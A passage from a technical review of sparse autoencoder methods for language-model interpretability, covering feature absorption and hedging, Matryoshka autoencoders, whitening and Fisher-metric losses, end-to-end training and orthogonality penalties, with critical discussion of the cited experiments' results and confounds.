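Suppose the animal example has only one latent, with the same encoder and decoder vector, and that 10% of tokens are about dogs and 30% about other animals. If the vector is p, the autoencoder misses the dog-specific part of every dog token, and the mean squared error is 0.10. The best vector lies 17 degrees from p towards c and has an error of 0.07, but it adds a small dog-specific component to the reconstruction of every animal token.

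Hedging also happens with features that aren't nested. If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one acquires a negative component of the other. In the artificial data, a stronger L1 penalty prevented mixing between features that were only weakly and positively correlated, but it didn't help with nested or negatively correlated features.

To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained autoencoder and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of the features that the new latents represented, the old decoder vectors should shift along the new ones. The old vectors did shift this way at every width from 128 to 65,536 latents, by more than random vectors would explain. The shift was much larger in autoencoders with 4,096 latents or fewer. In one example, the researchers added a single latent, which came to represent links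 to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most represented a more general attribute used for links to many kinds of file.

### Too few active latents

Features can also mix when there are enough latents but too few are allowed to be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from five orthogonal features, with an average of two active at a time. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An autoencoder with an average of two active latents learned all five correctly. When the average was 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first feature, even though training had started from the correct dictionary.

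A larger experiment with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, shows why. With only five active latents, the trained autoencoder had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary. Researchers often compare autoencoders by their reconstruction error at equal sparsity, and here they would have rejected the correct dictionary on that basis. Allowing 18 active latents also distorted some features, but many stayed correct.

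In these experiments, orthogonality helped identify the right number of active latents. The average absolute cosine between decoder vectors was lowest at that number, as one would expect when the true features are orthogonal. The same measure indicated a plausible number in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where it rose sharply below about 200 active latents. The latents also worked best on more than 100 classification tasks at roughly 200 active latents, while many public autoencoders use fewer than 100 active latents.

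However, the first-letter latents in Gemma-2-2B were most accurate with about 25 to 100 active latents, depending on the layer, so 200 is not a general optimum. Among other differences between the two tests, the classification test at layer 12 combined 16 latents per task, while the spelling test used only one.

The average cosine is also a poor indicator of absorption, because a dictionary could have absorption throughout and still look almost perfectly orthogonal on average. The autoencoders in this experiment had 32,768 latents, which form 537 million pairs. If every latent had a cosine of 0.71 with one parent, the average would rise by only about 0.00004, compared with an average of about 0.017 for random directions in Gemma-2-2B.

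### Matryoshka autoencoders

Several remedies for absorption change the geometry or the architecture. Some penalise overlap between decoder vectors, some build a hierarchy into the autoencoder, and *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses an encoder that picks latents one after another. Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, keep the ordinary encoder and decoder and put no condition on angles. They change only the reconstruction loss, which becomes

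L = Σ ‖h − ĥₘ‖²,

where ĥₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone and the sum runs over several values of m. The first few thousand latents, for instance, have to reconstruct every activation as well as they can without the rest.

In the dog example, suppose the "animal" latent is the only one in the smallest group. If it fires at 1 on a dog, the small reconstruction is (1, 0) and its squared error is 1. If it doesn't fire, the error is 2, so absorption now adds 1 to this error on every dog. Once the "animal" latent fires, the second latent only has to supply the remaining (0, 1), which is perpendicular to p. The loss therefore leads to the orthogonal dictionary here without any rule about angles, because the remainder after the best least-squares fit along a vector is always perpendicular to that vector.

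Bussmann and colleagues trained such autoencoders on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest containing 2,048. They compared these with BatchTopK autoencoders, which work like TopK but fix the number of active latents only on average over a batch. The results below are for 40 active latents per token.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
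| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka autoencoders were also better at removing one concept without disturbing others. On most tests, their performance held steady or improved as the dictionary grew, while other designs often got worse. Their main drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction and about 50% more training time. On models trained to play board games, they had no clear advantage and did slightly worse when many latents were active.

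Their decoder vectors also overlapped less, with a considerably lower average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour than in the BatchTopK autoencoders. Bussmann and colleagues also trained a smaller autoencoder on the decoder vectors to see how much the latents had in common. It explained 55% of the variance for the largest BatchTopK dictionary and 42% for the Matryoshka one. *Tree SAE* (2026) likewise treats high cosines between latents as a sign of composition. For nested concepts, overlap is only indirect evidence, since the vectors for "animal" and "dog" should overlap if each stands for the whole concept. The absorption rate is more direct because it depends on whether the general latent fires.

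The smallest group in a Matryoshka autoencoder is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so it is prone to hedging. In the dog example, the single latent in that group could reduce its error by tilting towards c. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka training reduces absorption but increases hedging. Absorption subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's encoder vector, while hedging adds some of it, so they gave the smaller groups less weight in the loss to make the two effects partly cancel. In an artificial example with one general and three specific features, a weight of 0.25 on the inner group gave an almost perfect result. In Gemma-2-2B, giving each group about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka design. But no single set of weights can balance the two effects for every feature.

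Tests on artificial data with known features support Matryoshka training. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, it detected the true features better than the other designs, although it reconstructed the activations poorly. It also did best when they made the hierarchy twice as deep, but many latents there were dead when few could be active. A modified auxiliary loss reduced the number of dead latents but did not eliminate them. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting keeps the early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same features return in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

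## Training sparse autoencoders under a different inner product

Standard training measures the reconstruction error r = h − ĥ by its Euclidean length. Training can instead minimise rᵀMr for another matrix M, but choosing M is the difficult part. For a given M, this is equivalent, as before, to ordinary training on the transformed activations M^½h, where M^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is M. The decoder vectors must also have length one in the new coordinates.

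### Two kinds of whitening

One candidate is M = Cov(h)⁻¹, the inverse covariance of the activations. The transformed activations then have the same variance in every direction, so an error in any direction is measured relative to the original variance in that direction. The Euclidean error, by contrast, mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a formula for how much reconstruction error this can hide. If the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs one direction that contains a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is 1/(1 − w) times the unexplained share of the total. With w = 0.9, an autoencoder that misses 2% of the total variance misses 20% of the variance outside that direction.

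The causal inner product gives a different M. Its matrix is Cov(γ)⁻¹ for unembedding vectors, but activations transform in the opposite way. Whitening replaces γ with Cov(γ)^−½γ, so the final activation h must become Cov(γ)^½h to keep the scores unchanged. This makes M = Cov(γ) for activations.

People call both procedures whitening, but they can rank the same two errors in opposite orders. Suppose the activations of the four-word model had variances of 100 and 1 along the two axes and no correlation. Under Cov(h)⁻¹, an error of Euclidean length one would have a squared norm of 0.01 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Under Cov(γ), which has the rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), the squared norms would be 0.5 and 0.25.

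### From logit differences to the Fisher metric

An error r in the final activation shifts the logit of token y by r · γ(y), up to sign. A shift that is the same for all tokens has no effect on the probabilities, so only differences matter. For two tokens y and y′ drawn independently and uniformly from the vocabulary,

E[(r · γ(y) − r · γ(y′))²] = 2 rᵀCov(γ)r.

The causal loss is thus the variance of the logit shifts over the vocabulary, or half the mean squared change in a logit difference. In the four-word model, the errors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same length. The first shifts the logits of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" by 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second shifts them by 0, 1, 0 and 1. The variances are 1.25 and 0.25, so the causal loss is five times as large for the first error.

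The same matrix appears when one measures the change in the probabilities themselves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log P(y | h) − log P(y | h + r) under the original probabilities. Let A(h) be the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so that log P(y | h) = h · γ(y) − A(h). Then

KL = A(h + r) − A(h) − r · γ̄ₕ,

where γ̄ₕ is the average unembedding vector under the model's prediction. The gradient of A is γ̄ₕ, so the first-order terms cancel. The second derivatives of A form the matrix Cov(γ | h), which leaves

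KL ≈ ½ rᵀCov(γ | h)r

for small errors. Cov(γ | h) is the Fisher information metric of the softmax. When all tokens are equally likely, it equals Cov(γ). On final-layer activations, the causal inner product is therefore the Fisher metric at the uniform distribution.

Trained models' predictions are rarely close to uniform. At h = (0, −10), the four-word model divides nearly all the probability between "king" and "queen". The error (0, 1) then changes only the scores of the two French words, which have almost no probability, but its penalty under Cov(γ) is still 0.25. Cov(γ) has the advantage of being the same for every text, so one can transform all the activations once before training.

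### A hierarchical autoencoder and its ablations

Muchane, Richardson, Park and Veitch tried out causal whitening in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, though only in a side experiment. Their main proposal was a new architecture based on the theory of concept hierarchies, in which the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a part that distinguishes corgis from other dogs. Each top-level latent, such as one for dogs, has its own small autoencoder. When the top-level latent is active, the small autoencoder projects the activation into a subspace of four or eight dimensions, picks one of 16 or 64 sublatents there, and adds the result to the reconstruction:

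ĥ = Σ (fⱼdⱼ + Uⱼ SAEⱼ(Vⱼh)), with the sum running over the active top-level latents.

Vⱼ maps into the subspace and Uⱼ maps back. A sublatent for corgis can fire only if its parent does, which removes one way absorption can happen, although a top-level latent could still specialise in corgis. The loss also includes the top level's own squared error, weighted by 0.1, so the general latents must be useful on their own.

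A further penalty encourages bi-orthogonality between the m top-level latents:

‖ED − diag(ED)‖ / (m² − m),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It comes from the result of Park, Choe and Veitch that the steering vector of one concept has zero dot product with the read-out vectors of separable concepts. Since ED doesn't depend on the coordinates, the penalty borrows from the causal framework without needing an M.

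Muchane and colleagues trained their autoencoders on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, taken from Wikipedia articles in many languages, with 32 active top-level latents per token. At every size, the hierarchical autoencoders reconstructed the activations better than standard TopK autoencoders and degraded Gemma's predictions less. A version with 64 sublatents per parent matched a standard autoencoder that took four times as much compute to run. However, some of the improvement may come from having more active units, because each active parent can add a sublatent, giving the hierarchical design up to 64 active units compared with 32 in the standard one.

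In the first-letter test, the hierarchical autoencoder showed less absorption than the standard one, and its absorption rose more slowly with dictionary size. To test for duplicate latents in different languages, Muchane and colleagues had a language model translate 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German, then compared the eight strongest latents on the last token of each version. English and French versions shared an average of 3.8 of the eight latents in the hierarchical autoencoder and 3.1 in the standard one. French and Spanish versions shared 5.1 and 4.4. For all six language pairs, the average was 0.7 to 0.9 higher in the hierarchical autoencoder.

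These runs used the Euclidean loss on activations scaled to length one, so their results are evidence for the architecture but don't test the effect of changing the inner product.

Muchane and colleagues trained a hierarchical autoencoder with 2,048 top-level latents on Gemma's unembedding vectors, using the 186,032 that remained after they discarded rare and meaningless tokens. They trained it both on the raw vectors and on vectors whitened by multiplying them by Cov(γ)^−½. With whitening, the latents for "Queen" included one for words about kings, one for words about women and one for words starting with "qu". "Chicago" activated a latent for American states, with a sublatent for the Midwest. Without whitening, they found no coherent meaning in the latents. They concluded that a non-Euclidean loss could make features far more interpretable.

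They compared the results qualitatively, by reading the top words for selected tokens, and reported no scores. They also left the other training settings unchanged, and these may have suited the unwhitened vectors less well. A more basic problem is that the data are the unembedding vectors themselves, so Cov(γ)⁻¹ is both the causal inner product and the inverse covariance of the data. The experiment can't show which of these roles made the difference. Final-layer activations would be a better test, because their inverse covariance differs from the causal inner product.

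They also removed the bi-orthogonality penalty and a small L1 penalty, separately and together, and saw no obvious decline in interpretability or hierarchy. They kept the bi-orthogonality penalty because it left fewer dead latents. The penalty was tiny, so its lack of other obvious effects is only weak evidence against bi-orthogonality. If the off-diagonal entries of ED were about 0.02, the typical size for random unit vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the penalty for a dictionary with 16,384 top-level latents would be about 0.000001 before the loss multiplies it by 0.1.

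### Whitening the activations

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) tested the other kind of whitening on ordinary autoencoders. They estimated the covariance of the activations from 20,480 activations for Pythia-160M and 32,768 for Gemma-2-2B, and computed a matrix W that whitens them. They gave the autoencoder W(h − μ), where μ is the mean activation, and multiplied its output by W⁻¹ before computing the error.

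Their argument for whitening comes from independent component analysis. In a simulation with two sparse sources mixed in two dimensions, they tried every pair of candidate directions on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 angles. The directions with the sparsest coefficients largely matched the true ones after whitening, but not before. This fits the earlier result that whitening leaves only a rotation to find, which sparsity can determine. But the simulation has as many sources as dimensions, while an autoencoder has many more latents than dimensions, so no whitening can make all the latents' directions orthogonal.

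The design also keeps the usual squared Euclidean reconstruction error. If E and D are the encoder and decoder in whitened coordinates, the network is an ordinary autoencoder with encoder EW and decoder W⁻¹D. Whitening affects only the scale of the latent values and the path of gradient descent. If decoder vectors have length one in whitened coordinates, a latent along a high-variance direction gets smaller values than it otherwise would, so its L1 penalty is lower. The study therefore tests whitened encoding and sparsity, not the loss rᵀCov(h)⁻¹r.

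Sarawatula and Klindt trained autoencoders with 16,384 and 65,536 latents on a middle layer of each model. The settings they list give 12 pairs of ReLU autoencoders and eight pairs of TopK autoencoders, where each pair has one trained with whitening and one without. The average scores on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, were as follows:

| | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
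| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preservation of the model's predictions | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Classification with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removal of a spurious correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted removal of a concept | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening made reconstruction slightly worse in both designs and improved classification with a single latent by about 5.5 percentage points. The two removal scores, which measure how selectively ablating latents deletes a concept, improved significantly only for ReLU. Its targeted removal score rose from 0.021 to 0.098, which Sarawatula and Klindt list among their main results as a 372% gain, but it was still below the score for TopK without whitening.

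The ReLU comparison also has a confound. The two autoencoders in a pair had the same penalty strength λ, but whitening rescales the latent values, so the same λ can lead to a different number of active latents. TopK fixes that number, so the gain in classification is the most reliable result.

Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that reconstruction suffered because whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as informative ones. Deshpande (2026), in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, used a loss that avoids this in principle. It compares the predictions of the best regularised linear probes fitted to the original activations with those of probes fitted to the reconstructions, averaged over many random targets. In a simplified setting without sparsity, leaving out a direction with variance s costs s under the squared error and 1 under full whitening, but

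(s / (s + λ))²

under Deshpande's loss, where λ is now the strength of the probes' regularisation. The cost is close to 1 for strong directions and close to 0 for weak ones. The loss can't detect a rotation of all the activations, because refitted probes would simply rotate too, so Deshpande added it to the squared error instead of replacing it.

In three pairs of autoencoders for GPT-2-small, the added term reduced the distortion of the probes' predictions by 10.6–11.4% on held-out activations, with no loss in reconstruction. The improvement was clear for about two thirds of random targets. However, the new autoencoders did worse on a standard task in which GPT-2 completes a sentence with the right name, and in one pair for Pythia, probes restricted to a few latents were no better. Deshpande avoids calling the loss a Fisher metric because it is meant to preserve what a new probe can read,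 not what the model's later layers read.

### Training on the model's outputs

At an earlier layer, a small error r changes the logits by about Jr, where J is the Jacobian. The approximation for the KL divergence then becomes

KL ≈ ½ rᵀGr,

where G = JᵀFJ is the matrix that Shafran and Geva computed for their 50 concepts, with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ for predicted probabilities p. An autoencoder trained to minimise the KL divergence of the outputs is therefore, for small errors, trained under the inner product G, and nobody has to compute G to do it.

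Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) introduced this method in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, before most of the work on inner products for autoencoders. They replaced an activation with its reconstruction, ran the rest of the frozen model, and minimised an L1 penalty plus the KL divergence between the new and original predictions. A second version added the squared errors at all later layers, to keep the reconstruction from producing the right output through unusual computations in those layers. The table compares three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2-small that degrade its predictions by similar amounts.

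| Training loss | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Increase in GPT-2's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Outputs | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Outputs and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Autoencoders trained on outputs thus needed at most about half as many active latents. Sarkar and Deka found a related inefficiency in autoencoders trained on squared error. When dictionary width for Gemma-2-2B grew 64-fold, the number of latents that fired grew 15.6-fold, but the number whose effect on the output exceeded a fixed threshold grew only 4.35-fold. Splitting could explain some of that gap, since both halves of a split latent may fall below the threshold.

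The output loss also changed the angles between decoder vectors, though it places no condition on them. Compared with the squared error, the average cosine between a decoder vector and its nearest neighbour was 0.166 lower when Braun and colleagues trained on outputs alone, and 0.04 lower when they included later layers. They read this as a sign of less feature splitting, but the larger drop may have a less favourable cause. Shafran and Geva found that the output in a single context is sensitive to only a few dozen directions. If many directions in the layer hardly affect the output, the loss barely constrains the decoder vectors along them. Their components along those directions could then be arbitrary, and arbitrary components in high-dimensional spaces tend to be nearly orthogonal. The results across random seeds fit this explanation, since two dictionaries trained only on outputs were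 quite different, while dictionaries trained with the squared error, or with later layers included, largely agreed.

Language-model ratings provided no evidence that training on outputs made the latents less interpretable. At similar numbers of active latents, the version with later layers scored about the same as the standard one.

End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step has to run the language model. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced the compute by training on squared error as usual and switching to a mixture of squared error and KL divergence for only the last 25 million tokens. In terms of inner products, the switch replaces the identity matrix with a weighted sum of the identity and G, so errors in every direction are penalized. This final stage closed 20–50% of the gap between the model's loss with reconstructions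 and its original loss. It mostly matched or beat full end-to-end training, but did worse with only 20 active latents.

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead leaves the autoencoder alone and adapts the language model to it with a small number of extra weights. Karvonen found that this achieved gains similar to those of his own method, and that combining the two added little. A very small, rank-two adapter to the autoencoder gave more than half the benefit. Much of the error that matters for the output therefore seems to have a simple form, and correcting it need not change which features the dictionary contains. The mixed results on SAEBench support this caution. ReLU autoencoders improved at classification with few latents and at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others, but got worse at removing spurious correlations.

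Researchers also use output KL only as a test. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) measures it after passing activations through the sparse code and again after deleting the latents with the largest values.

### Pulling the metric back to earlier layers

Mathematicians call G the pullback of the Fisher metric because J carries the metric on outputs back to an earlier layer. Several groups worked with it in 2026, mostly for steering.

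Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, computed G exactly at four layers of GPT-2-small and approximated its effect on Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, where building J would take thousands of passes per step. Their steering vector is the concept's read-out multiplied by a regularised inverse of G, which produces a given change in the concept with the smallest change in the output. They tested it on three verb forms and measured side effects as the KL divergence among unrelated words. When they replaced G with the identity matrix to isolate the value of the metric, the side effects were typically 1.3 times as large in GPT-2, 1.8 times in Llama and 2.5 times in Qwen. This is good evidence that G captures something the Euclidean metric misses, at least when steering grammatical concepts like these.

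A metric describes only small changes, and an autoencoder's errors may be too large for it. Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) tested this on prompts in *Prompt Geometry*. They took 200 messages to a bank's chatbot, made 50 one-token changes to each, and compared several distances between the prompts' embeddings with the resulting KL divergence in Qwen3-0.6B. The average rank correlation was 0.21 for Euclidean distance and 0.84 for a Fisher distance that adds up the metric along the straight line between the two prompts. So the Fisher metric can be informative about changes of realistic size. But the experiment used input embeddings and small models, and a reconstruction error at a middle layer may not resemble the effect of replacing a word.

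Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, learned a substitute for the metric because they considered J too computationally demanding for training. They trained an encoder so that distances between encoded activations matched distances between the model's probabilities for a short list of words, such as the days of the week. Steering along the learned geometry reached the intended answer in all four tasks in Llama-3.1-8B. The intermediate outputs were more natural than the baselines' for weekdays and months, but less natural for letters and ages. Oozeer and colleagues note that Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier defined the exact pullback metric but optimised steering paths directly without computing its Jacobian.

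Other papers define or recommend such a metric without computing it. Sarkar and Deka define the average of JᵀJ but call its exact computation intractable because it needs about 2,300 backward passes per text in Gemma-2-2B. They instead estimate the effects of latents from gradients. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) point out the mismatch between the Euclidean loss of sparse autoencoders and the pullback metric. In their experiments on 844 public autoencoders, they use only Euclidean measures of the activations' shape, and they leave a loss based on the model's predictions to future work. Park, Nief and colleagues leave the geometry of intermediate layers as an open question.

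None of these groups trained a sparse autoencoder with rᵀGr as its loss. The size of G is not the main obstacle, because

rᵀGr = (Jr)ᵀF(Jr)

requires only the vector Jr, and Cavanagh and colleagues compute products of this kind in a single pass without building J. But the KL divergence itself requires only a forward pass through the same layers, and it remains correct for large errors, so there is little reason to train on the approximation. An explicit G would be more useful for measuring angles between decoder vectors after training. Since G changes with every token, two latents can be orthogonal in one context and overlap in another, and any single figure for a whole dictionary would depend on the texts over which one averages.

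## Adding an orthogonality requirement to the training

Changing the reconstruction error affects the angles between decoder vectors only indirectly. Some researchers keep the Euclidean error and constrain the angles directly, hoping that latents with less overlap will correspond to cleaner concepts. They can add a penalty to the loss or change how the active latents are chosen.

### A penalty on nearest neighbours

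Absorption and composition both produce overlapping decoder vectors. For example, a latent for red squares overlaps with the latents for "red" and "square". Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, try to prevent both problems by adding a penalty to the BatchTopK loss. For m latents with decoder vectors d₁, d₂, …, the penalty is

(γ / m) Σᵢ (max cos(dᵢ, dⱼ))²,

where the maximum runs over all j other than i and γ sets the strength. Only the closest neighbour of each latent counts. The cosine keeps its sign, so a vector pointing the opposite way costs nothing, and a dictionary can still have opposite latents for male and female.

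Finding every latent's closest neighbour among 65,536 would mean comparing 2.1 billion pairs at each step. Korznikov and colleagues split the latents at random into eight chunks and search only within each chunk, which takes an eighth of the comparisons. Two near-duplicates still land in the same chunk about once in eight steps. If the chunk size is fixed, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the number of latents. Applying the penalty only at every fifth step, with five times the strength, worked about as well. Training then took 4–11% longer than for BatchTopK, while their Matryoshka autoencoder took 15% longer.

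On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 70 active latents, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% relative to BatchTopK. The results at layer 20 of two models were similar:

| Model and design | Variance explained | Cosine with nearest neighbour | Composition | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
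| Gemma-2-2B, OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |
| Llama-3-8B, BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.327 | 0.461 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3-8B, Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.149 | 0.323 | 0.022 |
| Llama-3-8B, OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.107 | 0.316 | 0.070 |

The penalty reduces reconstruction quality very little. However, Matryoshka training, which does not constrain the angles between feature directions, produces more overlap than OrtSAE but much less absorption, so low overlap is not a reliable sign of low absorption.

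### How much the scores show

Some of the improvement follows directly from the penalty. The composition score is the share of variance in the decoder vectors that a second, smaller autoencoder can reconstruct. Vectors that training has pushed apart are harder to reconstruct from shared parts, whether or not they represent meaningful features, and even random directions would score well.

The claim that OrtSAE finds 9% more distinct features has the same weakness. It means that 9% of OrtSAE's decoder vectors had a cosine below 0.2 with every vector in the BatchTopK dictionary, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's vectors had a cosine below 0.2 with every OrtSAE vector. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would also pass this test, because its closest neighbour among 65,536 random vectors has a cosine of only about 0.09. But a language model could describe OrtSAE's latents about as well as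 the others, so most of them are probably not noise. Korznikov and colleagues also give examples of BatchTopK latents that split sensibly. One that fires only on "Queen" is close to a sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the same word and one for royal titles.

The fall in absorption is better evidence, though not conclusive. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the score as the share of a concept's cases that the main latent misses and other latents cover. The penalty could lower this share by removing the "starts with S" component from the latent for "short", even if the main latent still failed to fire. The reconstruction would then lack that information, but a first letter accounts for so little of the variance that the added reconstruction error would be hard to notice. Measuring how often the main latent fires on the concept's cases would show whether it misses fewer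 of them.

On practical tasks, OrtSAE beat BatchTopK at removing spurious correlations and, by a smaller margin, at targeted removal of a concept. The two tied at classification using only a few latents and at changing one attribute of an entity without affecting others. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that the two removal scores are the least trustworthy of the four. Chanin repeated each test five times on one unchanged autoencoder and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different. For spurious correlations, the threshold was 0.031 when the test ablated ten latents and 0.086 when it ablated 500. OrtSAE's advantage at layer 20 was 0.014 in Gemma and 0.048 in Llama. With 500 latents ablated, both removal scores also got worse during training, and Chanin recommends against using either. Without those scores, OrtSAE only ties with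 BatchTopK on these tasks. Chanin's audit did not cover absorption.

### Fine-tuning a model around the dictionary

Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, penalise every pair of decoder vectors instead of only nearest neighbours. Their loss is

‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² + λ Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ)², with the sum running over all pairs i < j.

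Squaring makes opposite vectors as costly as duplicates. To save computation, they apply the penalty to 1,024 randomly chosen latents at each step.

They started from a public TopK autoencoder with 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and trained it further on mathematics problems with worked solutions. They used 20 active latents and four values of λ from 0 to 10⁻⁴. They then froze the decoder and inserted the autoencoder into Gemma, so that everything the later layers receive passes through it. Finally, they fine-tuned Gemma and the encoder with a small number of extra weights, following *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*.

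The overlap fell steadily as λ rose, while accuracy on a standard set of school mathematics problems did not change significantly. The latents were also about equally easy to describe at every λ. Given a description, a language model picked the matching text out of five about 40% of the time. The descriptions became less alike as λ rose, as measured by the average cosine between their sentence embeddings. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that separating the latents' directions also separates their meanings. However, the model with the strictest penalty used only about two thirds as many latents as the one without a penalty, which could also explain the drop in similarity. If the unused latents had been near-duplicates, the average similarity would fall even if the others kept their meanings.

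To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents for male first names and used 30 mathematics problems about men. In each problem they set the latent for the man's name to zero and another name's latent to 200, for 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 60.1% of answers from the version trained without a penalty and 70.9% from the version with the strictest one, with about the same mathematical accuracy. The old name disappeared almost completely in every version, even without a penalty, so the improvement was in inserting names rather than removing them. For five animals, insertion improved only from 90.6% to 93.4%. In Llama 3.2 1B, stricter penalties improved both the insertion and the removal of names.

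The theoretical argument for these interventions assumes that each latent is read using its decoder vector. Adding α to latent i then changes the reading for latent j by α dᵢ · dⱼ, which is zero only if the two decoder vectors are orthogonal. But an ordinary autoencoder reads latent j using its encoder vector eⱼ, so the change is α eⱼ · dᵢ. Muchane and colleagues penalise the product eⱼ · dᵢ in their hierarchical autoencoder.

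Mathematics is also a narrow test. When Miller and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text instead, the model's prediction loss stayed close to that of a model fine-tuned without an autoencoder, but its text was often factually wrong. They suspect that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the dictionary has latents.

### The identifiability claim

Miller and colleagues also claim that the penalty makes the features identifiable, meaning that only one decomposition fits the data. They rely on the coherence test for unique codes, which for 20 active latents requires a coherence below 1/39, or 0.026. For 65,536 vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the Welch bound is 0.020 and random vectors have a coherence of about 0.13, so the dictionary's coherence would have to be about a fifth of a random dictionary's. The penalty limits a sum over pairs, which can be small even if a few pairs are almost parallel,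 so a lower penalty does not show that the condition holds.

Even if it did, the codes would be unique only for a given dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that classical sparse recovery also assumes a correct model of how the data arise. The four autoencoders here all started from the same trained weights, so comparing them cannot show whether training would find the same dictionary again.

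One experiment suggests that sparsity may matter more than angles for repeatability across training runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that independently trained TopK autoencoders for GPT-2 shared on average only 6.4% of their 50 most important latents. Adding an L1 penalty raised this to 94.9%, without any constraint on the angles. The gain applies only to the most important latents, and much of it may come from one very strong direction in the activations, which the L1 penalty encourages a single latent to represent.

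### Choosing latents one at a time

An ordinary encoder scores all latents in one pass. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, based on experiments with handwritten digits, that such encoders implicitly rely on nearly orthogonal features and so struggle with correlated ones. Their alternative builds on matching pursuit, Mallat and Zhang's sparse coding algorithm. A companion study, *From Flat to Hierarchical*, applies this method to concept hierarchies.

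The encoder first sets the remainder r to the activation minus the bias. It picks the latent whose decoder vector d has the largest dot product with r, adds d · r to that latent's value, and subtracts (d · r)d from the remainder. It repeats this with the new remainder until it reaches a step limit or the remainder is small enough.

In the French contract example, r starts as (2.2, 1.6, 0). Its dot product is 2.6 with the legal vector (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 2.2 with the French vector (1, 0, 0), so the encoder picks the legal latent first, with a value of 2.6. That leaves (0.64, −0.48, 0). The encoder then picks the French latent, with a value of 0.64, which leaves (0, −0.48, 0). No decoder vector has a positive dot product with this remainder, so the procedure stops with the values 2.6 and 0.64 instead of the correct 2 and 1. If the two vectors had been perpendicular, two steps would have reconstructed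 the activation exactly.

Training therefore has a reason to make latents that fire together orthogonal. Each new remainder is perpendicular to the latent just chosen, because

d · (r − (d · r)d) = d · r − d · r = 0

when d has length one. It need not be perpendicular to earlier choices. In the example, the final remainder has a dot product of −0.38 with the legal vector. Latents that never fire together can overlap without causing this error. This suits a hierarchy in which the encoder first removes the general part of an activation, such as "animal", and then chooses one of several mutually exclusive details.

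*From Flat to Hierarchical* calls the corresponding geometry conditional orthogonality. Decoder vectors at different levels of the hierarchy must be orthogonal, while those at the same level may overlap. This condition differs from the result by Park, Choe and colleagues, although the paper presents it as a paraphrase. In their theorem, only the difference between "mammal" and "animal" is orthogonal to "animal", so a conditionally orthogonal latent would have to represent what distinguishes mammals from other animals. Unlike the theorem, the new definition also requires vectors at different levels to be orthogonal when they belong to unrelated branches.

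### Experiments with matching pursuit

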